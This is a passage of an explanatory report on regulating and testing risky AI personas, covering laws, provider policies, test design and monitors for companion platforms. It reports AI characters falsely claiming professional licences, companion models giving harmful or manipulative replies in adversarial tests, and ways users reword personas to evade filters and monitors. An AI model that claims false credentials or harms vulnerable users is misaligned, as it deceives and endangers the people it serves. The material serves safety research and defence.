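### Posing as a professional and acting as one

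Laws on health professionals restrict personas for adult users as well as for children. These laws take two forms, and an assistant can comply with one while breaking the other.

California's AB 489, *Health care professions* (2025), bans any term in an AI product's advertising or functionality that implies a licensed human professional is providing its care or advice. It also lets regulators enforce the state's existing rules on protected titles against companies that develop or deploy AI. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, and regulators do not have to show that anyone was hurt.

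The ban on implying that advice comes from a human professional restricts a combination of role and task. An assistant may give health information as an assistant, and a character may presumably be a surgeon in a hospital drama if it gives the user no medical advice. The problem arises when the surgeon assesses the user's own symptoms. The separate rules on protected titles could reach further, and the new sections contain no exception for fictional characters.

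"Emilie", the psychiatrist character in Pennsylvania's lawsuit, claimed to have a licence. AB 489 forbids that kind of claim in California, and a disclaimer beside the chat wouldn't remove it from the conversation.

Each professional board enforces the law in its own field. The California Board of Psychology's *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence* interprets the law as covering job titles, as well as clinical terminology and other representations that could make a consumer believe a licensed psychologist is answering. The board says it may investigate chatbots and can respond with cease-and-desist letters or citations.

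In Illinois, no company may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, according to the official synopsis of the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025). The Act's purpose clause includes protecting people seeking therapy from unqualified providers, including "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Licensed professionals may use AI within limits. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the degree of harm and the circumstances, according to the bill tracker Bill Sponsor (2025).

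An assistant that introduces itself as software and then offers a course of therapy avoids the ban in California's AB 489 on implying a human professional. The same offer is unlawful in Illinois because the law there bans the activity itself, whoever the client is, whatever their age, and however kind or competent the assistant may be.

Neither law distinguishes emergencies from routine care, although Abdullahi and colleagues found that the effect of a medical role differed between the two. AB 489 aims to prevent deception, so it would restrict a false claim to be an emergency physician in both settings, even where the role made the advice more accurate. A provider could keep much of the benefit by instructing the model to reason like an emergency physician while telling users that it is an AI.

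### China, the European Union and Congress

China's measures on human-like interaction services have been in force since 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published for comment in December 2025 restricted some unusually specific combinations. It would have banned providers from simulating the relatives of older users, presumably because an imitation son or daughter could exploit an older person's trust. It would also have required a guardian's consent before a minor could use a service for emotional companionship. The first rule covered only older users, so imitating the brother of a 30-year-old could be acceptable. The second allowed the combination if a guardian consented, but New York's Article 48 has no such consent provision.

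The EU AI Act restricts AI systems based on the harm they cause and does not list prohibited personas. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and they cover systems that distort behaviour in these ways even if the provider didn't intend it.

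A manipulative companion that persuades a lonely pensioner to hand over her savings could fall under either ban. The brutally honest counsellor may not count as manipulative, because it is open about its harshness, and a court would have to decide whether an eating disorder is a disability that the system exploits. Someone in a passing crisis, such as a recent bereavement, doesn't clearly fit any of the listed vulnerabilities. The Act can cover combinations its drafters didn't foresee, but it gives providers less guidance on which personas to restrict in advance.

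The United States has no federal equivalent. As introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in October 2025, the GUARD Act would require providers to verify users' ages and would ban AI companions for minors altogether. Boston 25 News reports that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI when New York signed its law a year later. For now, the same character can therefore be lawful for a 16-year-old in one state and unlawful in another.

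### What providers' own rules allow

Provider rules apply across state borders and can go into more detail than a statute. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives priority to OpenAI's own rules, then to instructions from developers (the businesses that build products on its models), and then to users' instructions. The December 2025 version divides OpenAI's rules into those that nobody can override and those that the company's system messages can change. Default guidelines, on matters such as tone, rank below users' instructions, and developers and users can change them freely.

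Suppose a developer builds a language app with a cheerful tutor and tells the model to discuss only Spanish. A user can ask the tutor to be sarcastic, because no higher-priority instruction forbids it. If the user asks the tutor to become a boyfriend, the model should follow the developer's instruction instead. Neither the developer nor the user can use a persona to make the model do something that OpenAI prohibits for everyone.

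This ranking reduces the need for a long list of forbidden combinations, but it only helps when instructions conflict. A user's request for the brutally honest counsellor might not conflict with any higher-ranked instruction until the counsellor is about to say something harmful. The model then has to recognise the danger while playing a character whose instructions make that harder. Some models often failed to do this in the persona experiments, which did not include OpenAI's current systems.

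In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that name combinations to avoid. With teenagers, the model should avoid immersive romantic role-play, first-person intimacy, and first-person sexual or violent role-play, even when it isn't graphic. It should also take extra care with body image and disordered eating. These limits still apply if the scene is called fictional or educational, which matters because a teenager who wants a simulated boyfriend will usually present him as a character in a story. The principles allow other fiction, and unlike New York's law, they do not exclude a character simply because it has feelings.

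Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out Claude's values and priorities. It lets businesses give Claude another name and personality, but not use the persona to make Claude abandon its core principles or deceive users in ways that damage their interests. For example, Claude can stay in character as "Aria" but should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The rule covers only sincere questions because a user who has asked Claude to play a human in a game may ask the same question as part of the game.

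Users can also adjust some of Claude's defaults, and one of these permissions closely resembles a combination guardrail. A user may ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. Claude can therefore follow this instruction for someone complaining about a dull job, but not for someone describing how little she has eaten. The constitution also lets users ask for blunt or harsh feedback, but that permission doesn't itself include the same condition, so Claude must rely on its general duty to care about the user's well-being to decide when bluntness has become dangerous.

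These documents can make finer distinctions than the state laws because they rely on a model to judge each conversation. That also makes them weaker as rules, because it is much harder for a regulator to check whether a model detected a sign of risk in the fortieth message than whether an app offers a girlfriend persona to a 15-year-old. The providers can also rewrite the documents whenever they like.

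Character.AI and Meta have relied on simpler age limits. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s, which removed their access to patient tutor characters as well as jealous boyfriend characters. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters while it developed a new version with parental controls. The suspension would also cover users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers.

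For adults, Meta has restricted some user-made characters according to who they imitate. In August 2025 the company told Reuters that its rules prohibited direct impersonation of public figures but allowed celebrity characters labelled as parodies. The label changes the context, making an otherwise forbidden imitation acceptable, at least if users notice and understand the label.

Meta's suspension left teenagers with access to its general assistant, which has separate protections for their age group. Removing the character menu therefore protects teenagers only to the extent that the assistant still follows its rules on romance, self-harm and eating disorders when they ask it to play someone else.

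## How could a forbidden combination be written down?

A provider that wants to restrict the brutally honest eating-disorder counsellor has to write its own rule, because none of the laws and company policies of 2025 and 2026 restricts a particular trait in a particular role. The rule could ban the combination by name, set conditions, add up a risk score, or ignore the persona and restrict what the assistant tells the user. Each type of rule requires different information, and people can get around each in different ways.

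### One counsellor, four rules

| Form | The rule for the counsellor | What the provider must know |
|---|---|---|
| List of banned pairs | No persona may combine "brutally honest" with "eating-disorder counsellor". | The persona's trait and role |
| Conditional rule | Soften the persona if it is harsh, and gives health advice, and the talk turns to food or weight, and the user is under 18 or shows signs of an eating disorder. | The persona, the task, and the user's age and health |
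| Risk score | Add 3 points for a harsh trait, 2 for a counselling role, 2 for talk of food or weight, and 3 for signs of an eating disorder. Block at 8 or more. | The persona, the task, the user's health, and a sensible weight for each |
| Output rule | Whatever the persona, no reply may encourage the user to skip meals or feel ashamed of eating. | The reply and the conversation around it |

A list of banned pairs of persona and context is the easiest rule to publish and to follow. The provider can check a persona before the first message and needs no information about the user. But the list would stop a novelist from drafting a scene with a cruel counsellor, and a lecturer from showing student therapists what bad practice sounds like. Users could also get around it by asking for a "recovery coach" who "tells it like it is", and if the provider bans those phrases, they will find others.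 The list also takes no account of age, so the provider can't ban a pair for minors and still allow it for adults.

Under a conditional rule, the provider sorts personas by meaning. A recovery coach can then count as a health adviser, so a synonym no longer evades the rule. The novelist is also usually allowed, although a mother who describes her daughter's symptoms might be mistaken for someone with an eating disorder. But the rule applies only when every condition is met, so a 15-year-old who claims to be 19 and mentions no symptoms escapes it, however harsh the counsellor. Errors by the provider's software also accumulate. If the software recognised each of the four conditions 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, the rule would take effect in only 66% of the cases it should cover.

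A risk score can still work despite some of those mistakes. The harsh counsellor discussing food with an ill user scores 10, and would still reach 8 if the software failed to recognise the role. But points add up even when the features have little to do with each other. If a writer recovering from anorexia asks a brutally honest editor to criticise a memoir chapter about food, that also scores 8, and the provider blocks an editor she has good reason to want. A user who wants the harsh counsellor can also lower the score by describing the persona in milder words. If "direct" and "coach" are worth 1 point each, a direct coach scores 7 with the same user on the same subject, which is too low to be blocked.

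Rewording the persona doesn't get around an output rule, which also covers the assistant's default manner and any character typed into the chat. But such a rule can fail in other ways. A careless version would stop the assistant from telling a patient to fast before surgery, or from writing a school bully who mocks a girl's lunch. The rule can also miss indirect harm. "So you went back for seconds" doesn't encourage anything, but it could hurt someone with an eating disorder, and a dozen such remarks could hurt her more. To catch them, the provider must still know something about the user or forbid them for everyone.

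For the counsellor, the output rule is the best starting point, because the harm comes from what the user reads. The persona matters insofar as it makes harmful replies more likely. A conditional rule is worth adding where individual replies look harmless but the damage builds up over weeks.

### Counting the combinations

To use any rule that refers to personas, the provider has to find out which combinations are dangerous. Imagine a small catalogue of 20 traits, 40 roles, 6 tasks and 3 user groups. It contains 20 × 40 × 6 × 3 = 14,400 full combinations. The number of distinct pairs is smaller:

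(20 × 40) + (20 × 6) + (20 × 3) + (40 × 6) + (40 × 3) + (6 × 3) = 1,358

Real catalogues are much larger. Giving each persona two traits instead of one would raise the number of full combinations to 136,800, and users who write their own personas don't choose from a catalogue.

Software testers have long faced the same problem, and one of their tools is the covering array, a set of tests chosen so that every pair of values appears in at least one test. A single test of a blunt counsellor discussing sleep with an adult covers six pairs, including blunt with counsellor and sleep with adult. But it covers only one of the 800 pairs of trait and role, so covering every pair takes at least 800 tests. Covering every triple takes at least 4,800, the number of ways to combine a trait, a role and a task. Both minimums are achievable in this catalogue because the tester can vary the remaining factors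 from one test to the next.

The case for covering arrays comes from studies of ordinary software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied software failures between 1999 and 2004 and found that one or two factors caused most of them. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives the example of a fault that appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. Testing all pairs would expose it. Some failures involve more factors, so NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six for strong assurance, but warns that this may still miss some defects.

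That advice doesn't reduce the number of tests here, because the catalogue has only four factors and covering every combination of four means running all 14,400. Covering arrays work best with many factors that have few values each, and NIST suggests keeping the number of values for each factor below about ten. A provider could merge the 40 roles into 8 families and the 20 traits into 5, which would reduce the full catalogue to 720 combinations. But it would then have to assume that a result for a dietitian also holds for an eating-disorder counsellor.

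The array of 800 tests also leaves a large gap, because it includes the brutally honest counsellor exactly once, in one of 18 possible settings of task and user group. If that setting is an adult who wants help with a sleep diary, the provider learns nothing about a teenager who asks whether she ate too much. With 4,800 tests, the counsellor discusses food once, with only one of the three user groups, so even the larger array may miss the case that worries the provider most.

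Language models are also harder to test than conventional programs, which usually fail every time the same conditions recur. A model may answer well nine times and badly the tenth, so a single pass proves little. *TestifAI* (2026) also criticises earlier uses of covering arrays in deep learning for aiming at coverage without modelling how the factors jointly affect behaviour. *ASTRAL* (2025) adapts the idea to the safety of language models, but it varies the request's subject, writing style and persuasion technique, not the assistant's persona.

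Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, measured what a covering array misses. They tested models that answer questions about photographs, and degraded the photograph, the wording of the question, or both. For each of 1,500 questions, they tested 40 single changes and all 400 joint changes. On two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of the questions that survived all 40 single changes failed under at least one joint change, even though fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests on those questions failed. A pairwise covering array of 25 tests found only 53% to 57% of the questions that failed only under joint changes. A set of 25 tests chosen based on other models' failures found about 80%.

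Blurred photographs and misspelt questions differ greatly from personas, so the percentages won't carry over. Learning from other models might still help, since models also agree fairly well on which prompted personas are worst. A provider could begin with combinations that failed in other models and add those that clinicians suspect. It should also test a random sample, because people won't think of every risky combination. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) likewise recommends supplementing covering arrays with methods such as random sampling.

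A program could also search for failures. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) starts with random combinations of features for a user's request, keeps those that draw the worst answers, and then recombines and alters them. In tests of model safety and in-car navigation, it found on average 2.5 times as many failures as existing methods. A provider could search over personas in the same way. However, a search that concentrates on weak spots can't measure how often a combination fails in general, which the provider needs to know to set a threshold.

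### From test results to a threshold

The provider first has to decide what counts as harm. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) combined the likelihood of harm with its severity and considered whether the advice included adequate safeguards. For the counsellor, clinicians might count a reply as harmful if it encourages starvation, shames the user or discourages treatment, and give the most weight to encouraging starvation.

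A provider should also decide before testing whether to count harmful replies or conversations that contain them. If 2% of replies are harmful and the failures are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has a 33% chance of containing at least one harmful reply, and the provider could truthfully report either number.

Next, the provider runs each suspected combination many times, with several wordings, and compares the rate of harmful replies with a limit. Suppose it tolerates a harmful reply in at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of test conversations. The brutally honest counsellor gives a harmful reply in 30 of 200 conversations, or 15%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 21%, so the combination is clearly over the limit. A blunt fitness coach gives a harmful reply in 8 of 200, or 4%. The interval runs from 2% to 8%, so the provider can't tell whether the true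 rate is within the limit. It could run more conversations and use a mild restriction in the meantime.

For a harm that could kill someone, it makes sense to block the combination by default and allow it only when the whole confidence interval for the failure rate is below the limit. A low limit requires a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, the provider needs about 3,000 conversations with no failures.

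Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. If 800 combinations all had true rates exactly at the limit, about 20 would appear clearly above it by chance. The provider should therefore repeat the test on new conversations before it restricts a combination.

Testing the full catalogue at 200 conversations per combination would require 2.88 million conversations. Sorokin and colleagues assume five seconds per test in their example. At that speed, even if each conversation were a single exchange, the full catalogue would take 167 days on one machine, while 800 combinations would take nine. More machines would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the work of the clinicians who check the grading.

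Test results apply only to the system tested. A new model, a new filter or a change to memory can make an old restriction unnecessary or a safe persona dangerous. Each rule should include the model version tested and a review date. When the model changes, the provider can retest the known failures first, then a sample of the combinations that passed before.

### Responses short of a ban

If a combination exceeds the limit, the provider may only need to soften the trait, for instance by changing "brutally honest" to "frank but kind". Traits come in degrees, which an on/off list ignores. When Feng and colleagues steered a model from less to more "outgoing" in four steps, its score for that trait rose from 23 to 45, 85 and then 98 out of 100. They also had the model decide before each reply how strongly each trait should show. A similar system might let a counsellor be blunt about a missed appointment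 and gentle about a missed meal. Their benchmark measured whether replies suited the character and the moment, so it doesn't show that the adjustments make a persona safer.

If the danger comes from false authority, the provider can remove the claim to credentials and keep the character's way of talking. Besides deleting "licensed" from the description, the provider would also need to instruct the model to deny having a licence, since Pennsylvania's investigator got "Emilie" to claim one just by asking. These changes wouldn't address the counsellor's harshness, which hurts users whether or not they believe the credentials are real.

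A fixed safety instruction is text that the user can't edit. It might require the counsellor to drop the harsh manner and suggest professional help as soon as the user mentions restricting food. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends this kind of redirection, with crisis contacts where needed, and suggests using both system prompts and output filters. An instruction alone may not be enough, since the reminder Guo and colleagues tested prevented only some of the unsafe responses.

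Topic limits suit some roles better than others. A sarcastic boyfriend character can decline to discuss calories without changing much, but an eating-disorder counsellor can do little without discussing food. The provider could instead require proof of age, which would keep the harsh counsellor away from most 15-year-olds but not from adults with anorexia.

Whichever change the provider makes, the new configuration needs its own test. A kinder-sounding adjective may not make the counsellor safer, just as "cautious" had inconsistent effects on Abdullahi and colleagues' emergency physician persona.

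### What counts as flattery?

A tested rule can still fail if people disagree about what it means. New York's Article 48 will forbid assistants to flatter minors or imply an "authority figure role". The signed text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), defines neither term. A maths tutor that tells a pupil she handled the hardest step beautifully may be flattering her or giving accurate feedback. "Authority figure" could cover only characters with real power over a child, such as a head teacher or a police officer, or also a chess coach.

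The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a New York business group's memo opposing an earlier draft, similarly argues that under the ban on personal opinions, an AI tutor could break the law by telling a pupil, "I think you did a great job on that answer." The signed law includes that ban, but not some of the memo's other targets, such as a ban on the word "I". Atkins (2026) reports in *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* that business groups called the law unconstitutionally vague after it was signed. US courts can strike down a law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids.

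This uncertainty affects users before any court resolves it. A cautious provider might remove all praise from its tutor while a bolder one might change nothing, so two children could get very different assistants under the same law.

A precisely worded rule shows people exactly how to avoid it. If flattery meant only superlatives about the user, an assistant could still call a child's poem "publishable." Lawmakers can sometimes borrow a standard that courts already know, as Article 48 does when it uses federal law to define sexually explicit conduct. According to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), a pending New York bill, S7263A, would forbid operators to knowingly let a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional where the same act would be unlawful for a person. No comparable body of law defines flattery, but the attorney general could fill the gap because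 Article 48 lets her issue rules to carry out the law.

A provider can write a more testable definition for its own use. It might define flattery as praise noticeably higher than independent graders would give the same work, and add examples of replies that do and don't qualify. Several people could then label a few hundred replies separately. If they disagree on a third of the replies, the provider can't expect users or a classifier to apply the rule consistently, and the wording needs more work.

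### What the provider must learn about the user

The counsellor is most dangerous to someone who is already ill, so a single rule for all users will be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Kempermann and colleagues measured a related problem with default assistants. They collected answers to health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another model rate the safety of each answer with and without a description of the person asking. For highly vulnerable people, adding the description lowered the ratings of the same answers from about 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") on a seven-point scale. The researchers did not formally validate the model's ratings against human experts, so the size of the drop is less certain than its direction.

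They also tried adding facts about the user to the question, up to five at a time. Some were facts people said they would likely mention, and others were facts professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither set closed the gap. A provider therefore can't assume that users will volunteer everything a rule depends on. It has to ask them, check documents, or infer the facts from what users write.

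Age is the simpler case because the provider can check it once and delete the evidence, as New York will require. But the check also burdens adults, who must prove that they are not children, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the available methods differ in privacy risk and reliability. The law may also discourage providers from looking for further signs of a user's age. Legal 500 suggests that an operator might not be liable for a minor who gets past a compliant check if it doesn't actually know the user's age. An operator that also scanned conversations for signs of youth could gain that knowledge and lose this defense.

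Distress is harder because it can change within an hour. A provider has to analyse intimate conversations continually to detect it, including those of the great majority of users who are well. If the provider stores a mistaken label of "possible eating disorder", it could change how an assistant treats someone for months. A correct label is sensitive too, because hackers could steal it, and the Future of Privacy Forum warns that law enforcement and other outsiders may want such profiles. Users who learn that mentioning a skipped lunch will change how their companion behaves may stop mentioning such things, and the provider then loses the signal it relies on.

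New York's limit on using what a minor revealed in earlier sessions has no exception for protecting the minor, so privacy and safety can conflict. If a girl mentioned an eating disorder last week and asks about dieting today, the limit, read literally, would prevent an assistant from answering more carefully because of what she said.

Some designs need less information. A provider can look for distress only within the current conversation and discard the result afterwards. It can also run the analysis on the user's device, although the Future of Privacy Forum cautions that this may not be possible when the assistant must process a long history. The most private option is to make the counsellor gentler with everyone whenever the subject is food or weight. Healthy adults would lose some of the bluntness they asked for, but the provider would not have to find out who is ill.

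## How can a platform catch risky personas at creation and in conversation?

A rule against high-risk combinations needs software and people to apply it. Suppose a creator on a companion platform submits a character called Coach Dana. The creator writes that she helps people recover from eating disorders, is brutally honest and never sugar-coats. Her greeting is "So, what did you eat today?" The platform can check Dana at submission, test her before publication, and monitor her conversations with real users.

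### Before Dana goes public

The simplest check is a keyword filter, which compares the form with a list of forbidden words. Dana's form contains no slurs or profanity, so a filter like Character.AI's would accept it. The platform could add "eating disorder" to the list, but the filter would then also block gentle characters meant to support recovery.

Next, a language model or a smaller trained classifier can read the whole form and compare it with the platform's written rule. This check can detect that Dana gives health advice and that her manner is harsh. But it can only assess what the creator wrote, which on Character.AI is often very little. If Dana's form contained only her name and her greeting, a question about food, the model could not tell whether she was a dietitian, a chef or a mother.

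Test conversations can fill some of this gap. The platform runs the character privately, has a program send it messages relevant to the rule, and grades the replies. This shows how the model plays Dana, although the result depends on which messages the program sends.

Human reviewers can then check the doubtful cases. They may recognise satire that the software took literally, or ask a clinician about Dana, but they are too slow and expensive to read millions of forms.

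### What audits of custom assistants found

OpenAI uses automated systems, human review and user reports to find custom GPTs that break its rules. Two research teams have examined the violating GPTs that these methods miss.

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) searched OpenAI's GPT Store with words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework". They tested 782 GPTs against three OpenAI rules, which prohibited GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, violations of other people's privacy, and academic dishonesty. GPT-4o wrote five direct requests for each GPT based on its title and description, then judged the replies against a more detailed version of the rule. A GPT failed if any of its replies broke the rule.

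Overall, 58.7% of the GPTs failed. The rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. The overall figure isn't an estimate for the whole store, because it depends on how many GPTs of each kind the searches returned.

Most of the failures came from the underlying model rather than the customisation. The researchers also sent the requests for 688 of the GPTs to plain GPT-4, which failed in 348 of the 382 cases where the custom GPT had failed. A reviewer who read only the creators' instructions would therefore have missed the main cause. The test was also stricter than OpenAI's rule on romance, because a GPT could fail by playing a partner when asked, even if its creator had not dedicated it to companionship.

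Small changes to a request could change whether a GPT helped or refused. One cybersecurity GPT helped with a monitoring tool for network administration, refused when told that the person being monitored had not consented, and helped again when consent wasn't mentioned.

The automated judge agreed with a human annotator on 39 of 40 direct exchanges, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. The researchers had also planned to use requests framed as stories or role-play. They dropped these from the main study because three annotators who labelled some of these exchanges agreed with each other barely more often than chance. This is a serious gap for companion platforms, where role-play is the main activity. If people can't agree on whether a fictional scene breaks a rule, a platform has no reliable standard to test its software against.

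The evaluation cost $10.06, or just over a cent per GPT. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that a five-minute human review would cost about $1.25 in wages, and note that repeated exposure to disturbing material can harm moderators. They treat their failure rates as a lower bound because longer conversations may reveal violations that single requests miss.

*GPTracker*, by Shen, Shen and colleagues, covered far more GPTs in less depth. Over eight months in 2024, they collected details of 755,297 GPTs through the store's search function. A language model scored their names, descriptions and suggested opening messages, and human reviewers helped identify 2,051 GPTs (0.27%) that broke OpenAI's rules.

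This is probably an undercount, because outsiders can't read a GPT's instructions. The team also left out legal, financial and health advice because OpenAI's rules on those subjects had become unclear, so they would not have counted a GPT like Dana. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier manual review of 1,000 GPTs that found eight violations, or 0.8%.

### Why most flags would be wrong

When violations are this rare, even an accurate screen mostly flags harmless characters. In an invented example, creators submit 1,000,000 new characters, of which 0.5% are high-risk. An automated screen catches 90% of the high-risk characters and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. A second check of only the flagged characters confirms 90% of the high-risk ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones.

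| Invented example | High-risk | Harmless | Total | Share high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5% |
| Flagged by the screen | 4,500 | 19,900 | 24,400 | 18% |
| Confirmed by the second check | 4,050 | 995 | 5,045 | 80% |

The 18% comes from Bayes' rule, which combines the screen's accuracy with how common the problem is:

(0.90 × 0.005) ÷ (0.90 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.995) = 0.184

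If the platform blocked every character that the screen flagged, more than four in five of those decisions would be wrong. The second check reduces that share to less than one in five. At five minutes per character, it also cuts human review time from about 2,030 hours for all 24,400 flags to 420 hours for the 5,045 that remain.

These gains depend on the two checks making different mistakes. If a similar model read the same form again, it might wrongly confirm 40% of the harmless characters that were flagged, and only 34% of the remaining flags would be right. A test conversation is a better second check because it provides new evidence.

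The second check can't catch the 500 high-risk characters that the screen missed, and it clears another 450 by mistake. The platform therefore publishes 950 high-risk characters, and Dana could be one of them. Lowering the screen's threshold would catch more high-risk characters, but it would also flag more harmless ones.

### What the platform can't know at creation

However carefully a platform reads Dana's form, it can't learn anything about her users. She might talk to a healthy 40-year-old screenwriter and, later the same day, to a 15-year-old who has stopped eating lunch.

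The character may also change after approval. Shen and colleagues found that creators often updated their GPTs, so users may encounter a version that nobody reviewed. A platform can repeat its checks after each edit. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that a character's behaviour can drift during a long conversation even without edits.

Private characters can escape review. OpenAI reviews GPTs before their creators publish them in the store, but that process doesn't cover GPTs kept private. A platform could run automated checks on private characters too, but outside researchers and other users wouldn't be able to find and report them.

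Users of a general assistant can also type Dana's description into an ordinary chat, where there is no form to check. Some creators disguise what a character is for, so the platform can't rely on the form even when there is one.

### Monitoring the conversation

A platform can monitor users' messages, the assistant's replies or both. It could learn from the messages that Dana's user is skipping lunch, and it could check the replies to stop a harmful one before she reads it. The monitor needs to see enough of the conversation to interpret each message. For example, "That's the spirit" is harmless after a good exam result but dangerous after "I skipped lunch again."

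General moderation tools have performed poorly on real failures. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 68 conversations from publicly reported incidents, wrote a corrected version of each, and ran ten moderation systems on both sets. It found a significant gap in protection. It attributed 76% of the incidents it reviewed to flaws in the model and only 15% to deliberate abuse, which suggests that a monitor designed only to catch attackers would miss most failures. But it selected incidents that harmed the company running the chatbot, usually by damaging its reputation, so the proportions may differ for incidents that harm users.

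*AICompanionBench* (Ren and Ebrahimi, 2026) tested 20 language models as monitors on 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. The models could be effective at detecting explicit harm but were limited in detecting implicit harm. Dana's "That's the spirit" is an example of implicit harm, because the words themselves don't mention starvation.

### CompanionSafe: turning failed tests into a monitor

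In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test for companion characters, then trained a monitor on the failures it exposed. The test, CompanionEval, covers 13 kinds of harm, including self-harm, sexual misconduct, manipulation and disregard for the user's feelings. For each kind, they generated 100 simulated users with different ages, jobs, states of mind and social circumstances. GPT-4o wrote a companion to suit each user and a scenario likely to bring out the harm, giving 1,300 settings in all.

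Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, with instructions to provoke the harm in question. The model under test received only the character's name, description and personality, along with the conversation so far. The researchers ran every setting on ten models, in conversations of one, three, five and seven exchanges. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the harm had occurred. On a sample of 390 conversations, its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators.

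On average, 9.8% of conversations with one exchange were unsafe, compared with 28.1% of those with seven. At seven exchanges, the rate ranged from 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 57.9% for Qwen3-32B. In 84% of the seven-exchange conversations that became unsafe, the character's first reply was acceptable. A platform that tested Dana with single messages could therefore miss most of the failures a longer test would reveal.

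The increase doesn't prove that characters get worse as they talk, because a longer conversation also gives them more chances to fail. If each reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being unsafe, about 51% of the seven-exchange conversations would contain an unsafe reply, which is well above the actual rate.

The rates also depend on how hard the simulated user pushes. In a trial on three models, 5.1% to 18.7% of conversations were unsafe, depending on which model played the user. The researchers chose the user model that provoked the most failures, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

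Liao and colleagues also report that the five safest models did worse on four harms specific to relationships (9.5%) than on the other nine (6.4%). Almost all of this difference comes from "infidelity", in which the companion expresses attachment to someone else or implies a sexual relationship with them. The other three relationship harms average about 6.5%. Some users would see a boyfriend character's cheating as part of the story, so this result is weak evidence that the models are less safe in relationships.

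To train the monitor, CompanionGuard, the researchers found the first unsafe reply in each failed conversation. The conversation up to and including that reply became an unsafe example. If there was an earlier reply, the conversation up to that earlier reply became a safe example. They trained the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 on 16,846 of these examples and kept another 857 for testing.

The table compares CompanionGuard with other systems that received the same list of harms. The first two result columns are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms). The last column gives the published score, from 0 to 100, for identifying the right kind of harm.

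| System | Unsafe examples caught | Safe examples wrongly flagged | Score for kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 74% | 27% | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 44% | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 73% | 55.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | 36% | 51.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 46% | 19% | 37.4 |
| Llama Guard 3, before training | 16% | 3% | 20.2 |

Two systems caught more unsafe replies than CompanionGuard but gave far more false alarms. CompanionGuard was also the best at identifying the kind of harm, which would help a platform choose a response. Its weakest category was disregard for the user's feelings, where its F1 score was 24 out of 100. A blunt dismissal by Dana could fall into that category.

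A false-alarm rate of 27% would be unworkable if it applied to every reply, but the test was unusually hard because its safe examples came from conversations in which the next reply was unsafe. Some of the "false" alarms may therefore have been early warnings.

On real conversations, CompanionGuard gave fewer false alarms but missed most of the harmful ones. The researchers tested it without further training on CompanionHarm, a collection of 1,391 companion conversations. The published scores imply that it caught 133 of the 420 harmful conversations (32%) and wrongly flagged 81 of the 971 harmless ones (8%). At those rates, if only 1% of a platform's conversations were harmful, fewer than 4% of CompanionGuard's flags would be correct. On the Replika conversations that Ren and Ebrahimi compiled, the scores imply that it caught at most 54% of the harmful ones.

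Liao and colleagues stress that CompanionGuard still outperformed the untrained classifier on both collections. That supports training on simulated failures, but the drop from 74% to 32% suggests that simulated conversations differ too much from real ones for a platform to rely on simulations alone. The team didn't test whether blocking or rewriting flagged replies makes the rest of a conversation safer.

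### PSG-Agent: a different threshold for each user

CompanionGuard applies the same standard to every user. In *PSG-Agent*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) designed a guardrail whose standard depends on the user. In their example, advice to take an over-the-counter painkiller for a headache is fine for a healthy adult but could seriously harm someone on blood thinners. They built it for agents, which are assistants that can make plans and use tools, and it works without retraining the underlying model.

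First, a language model reads the chat history and the current message and fills in a profile of the user. The profile includes the user's current emotional state and stable attributes such as age, health and personality. The model gives a confidence score and a reason for each entry, or marks it as unknown.

A second component uses the profile to estimate the risk of the request. For an action *a*, a user profile *U* and the earlier conversation *C*, Wu and colleagues define the risk as

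*R*(*a* | *U*, *C*) = Σ *w*<sub>d</sub> · *r*<sub>d</sub>(*a* | *U*, *C*)

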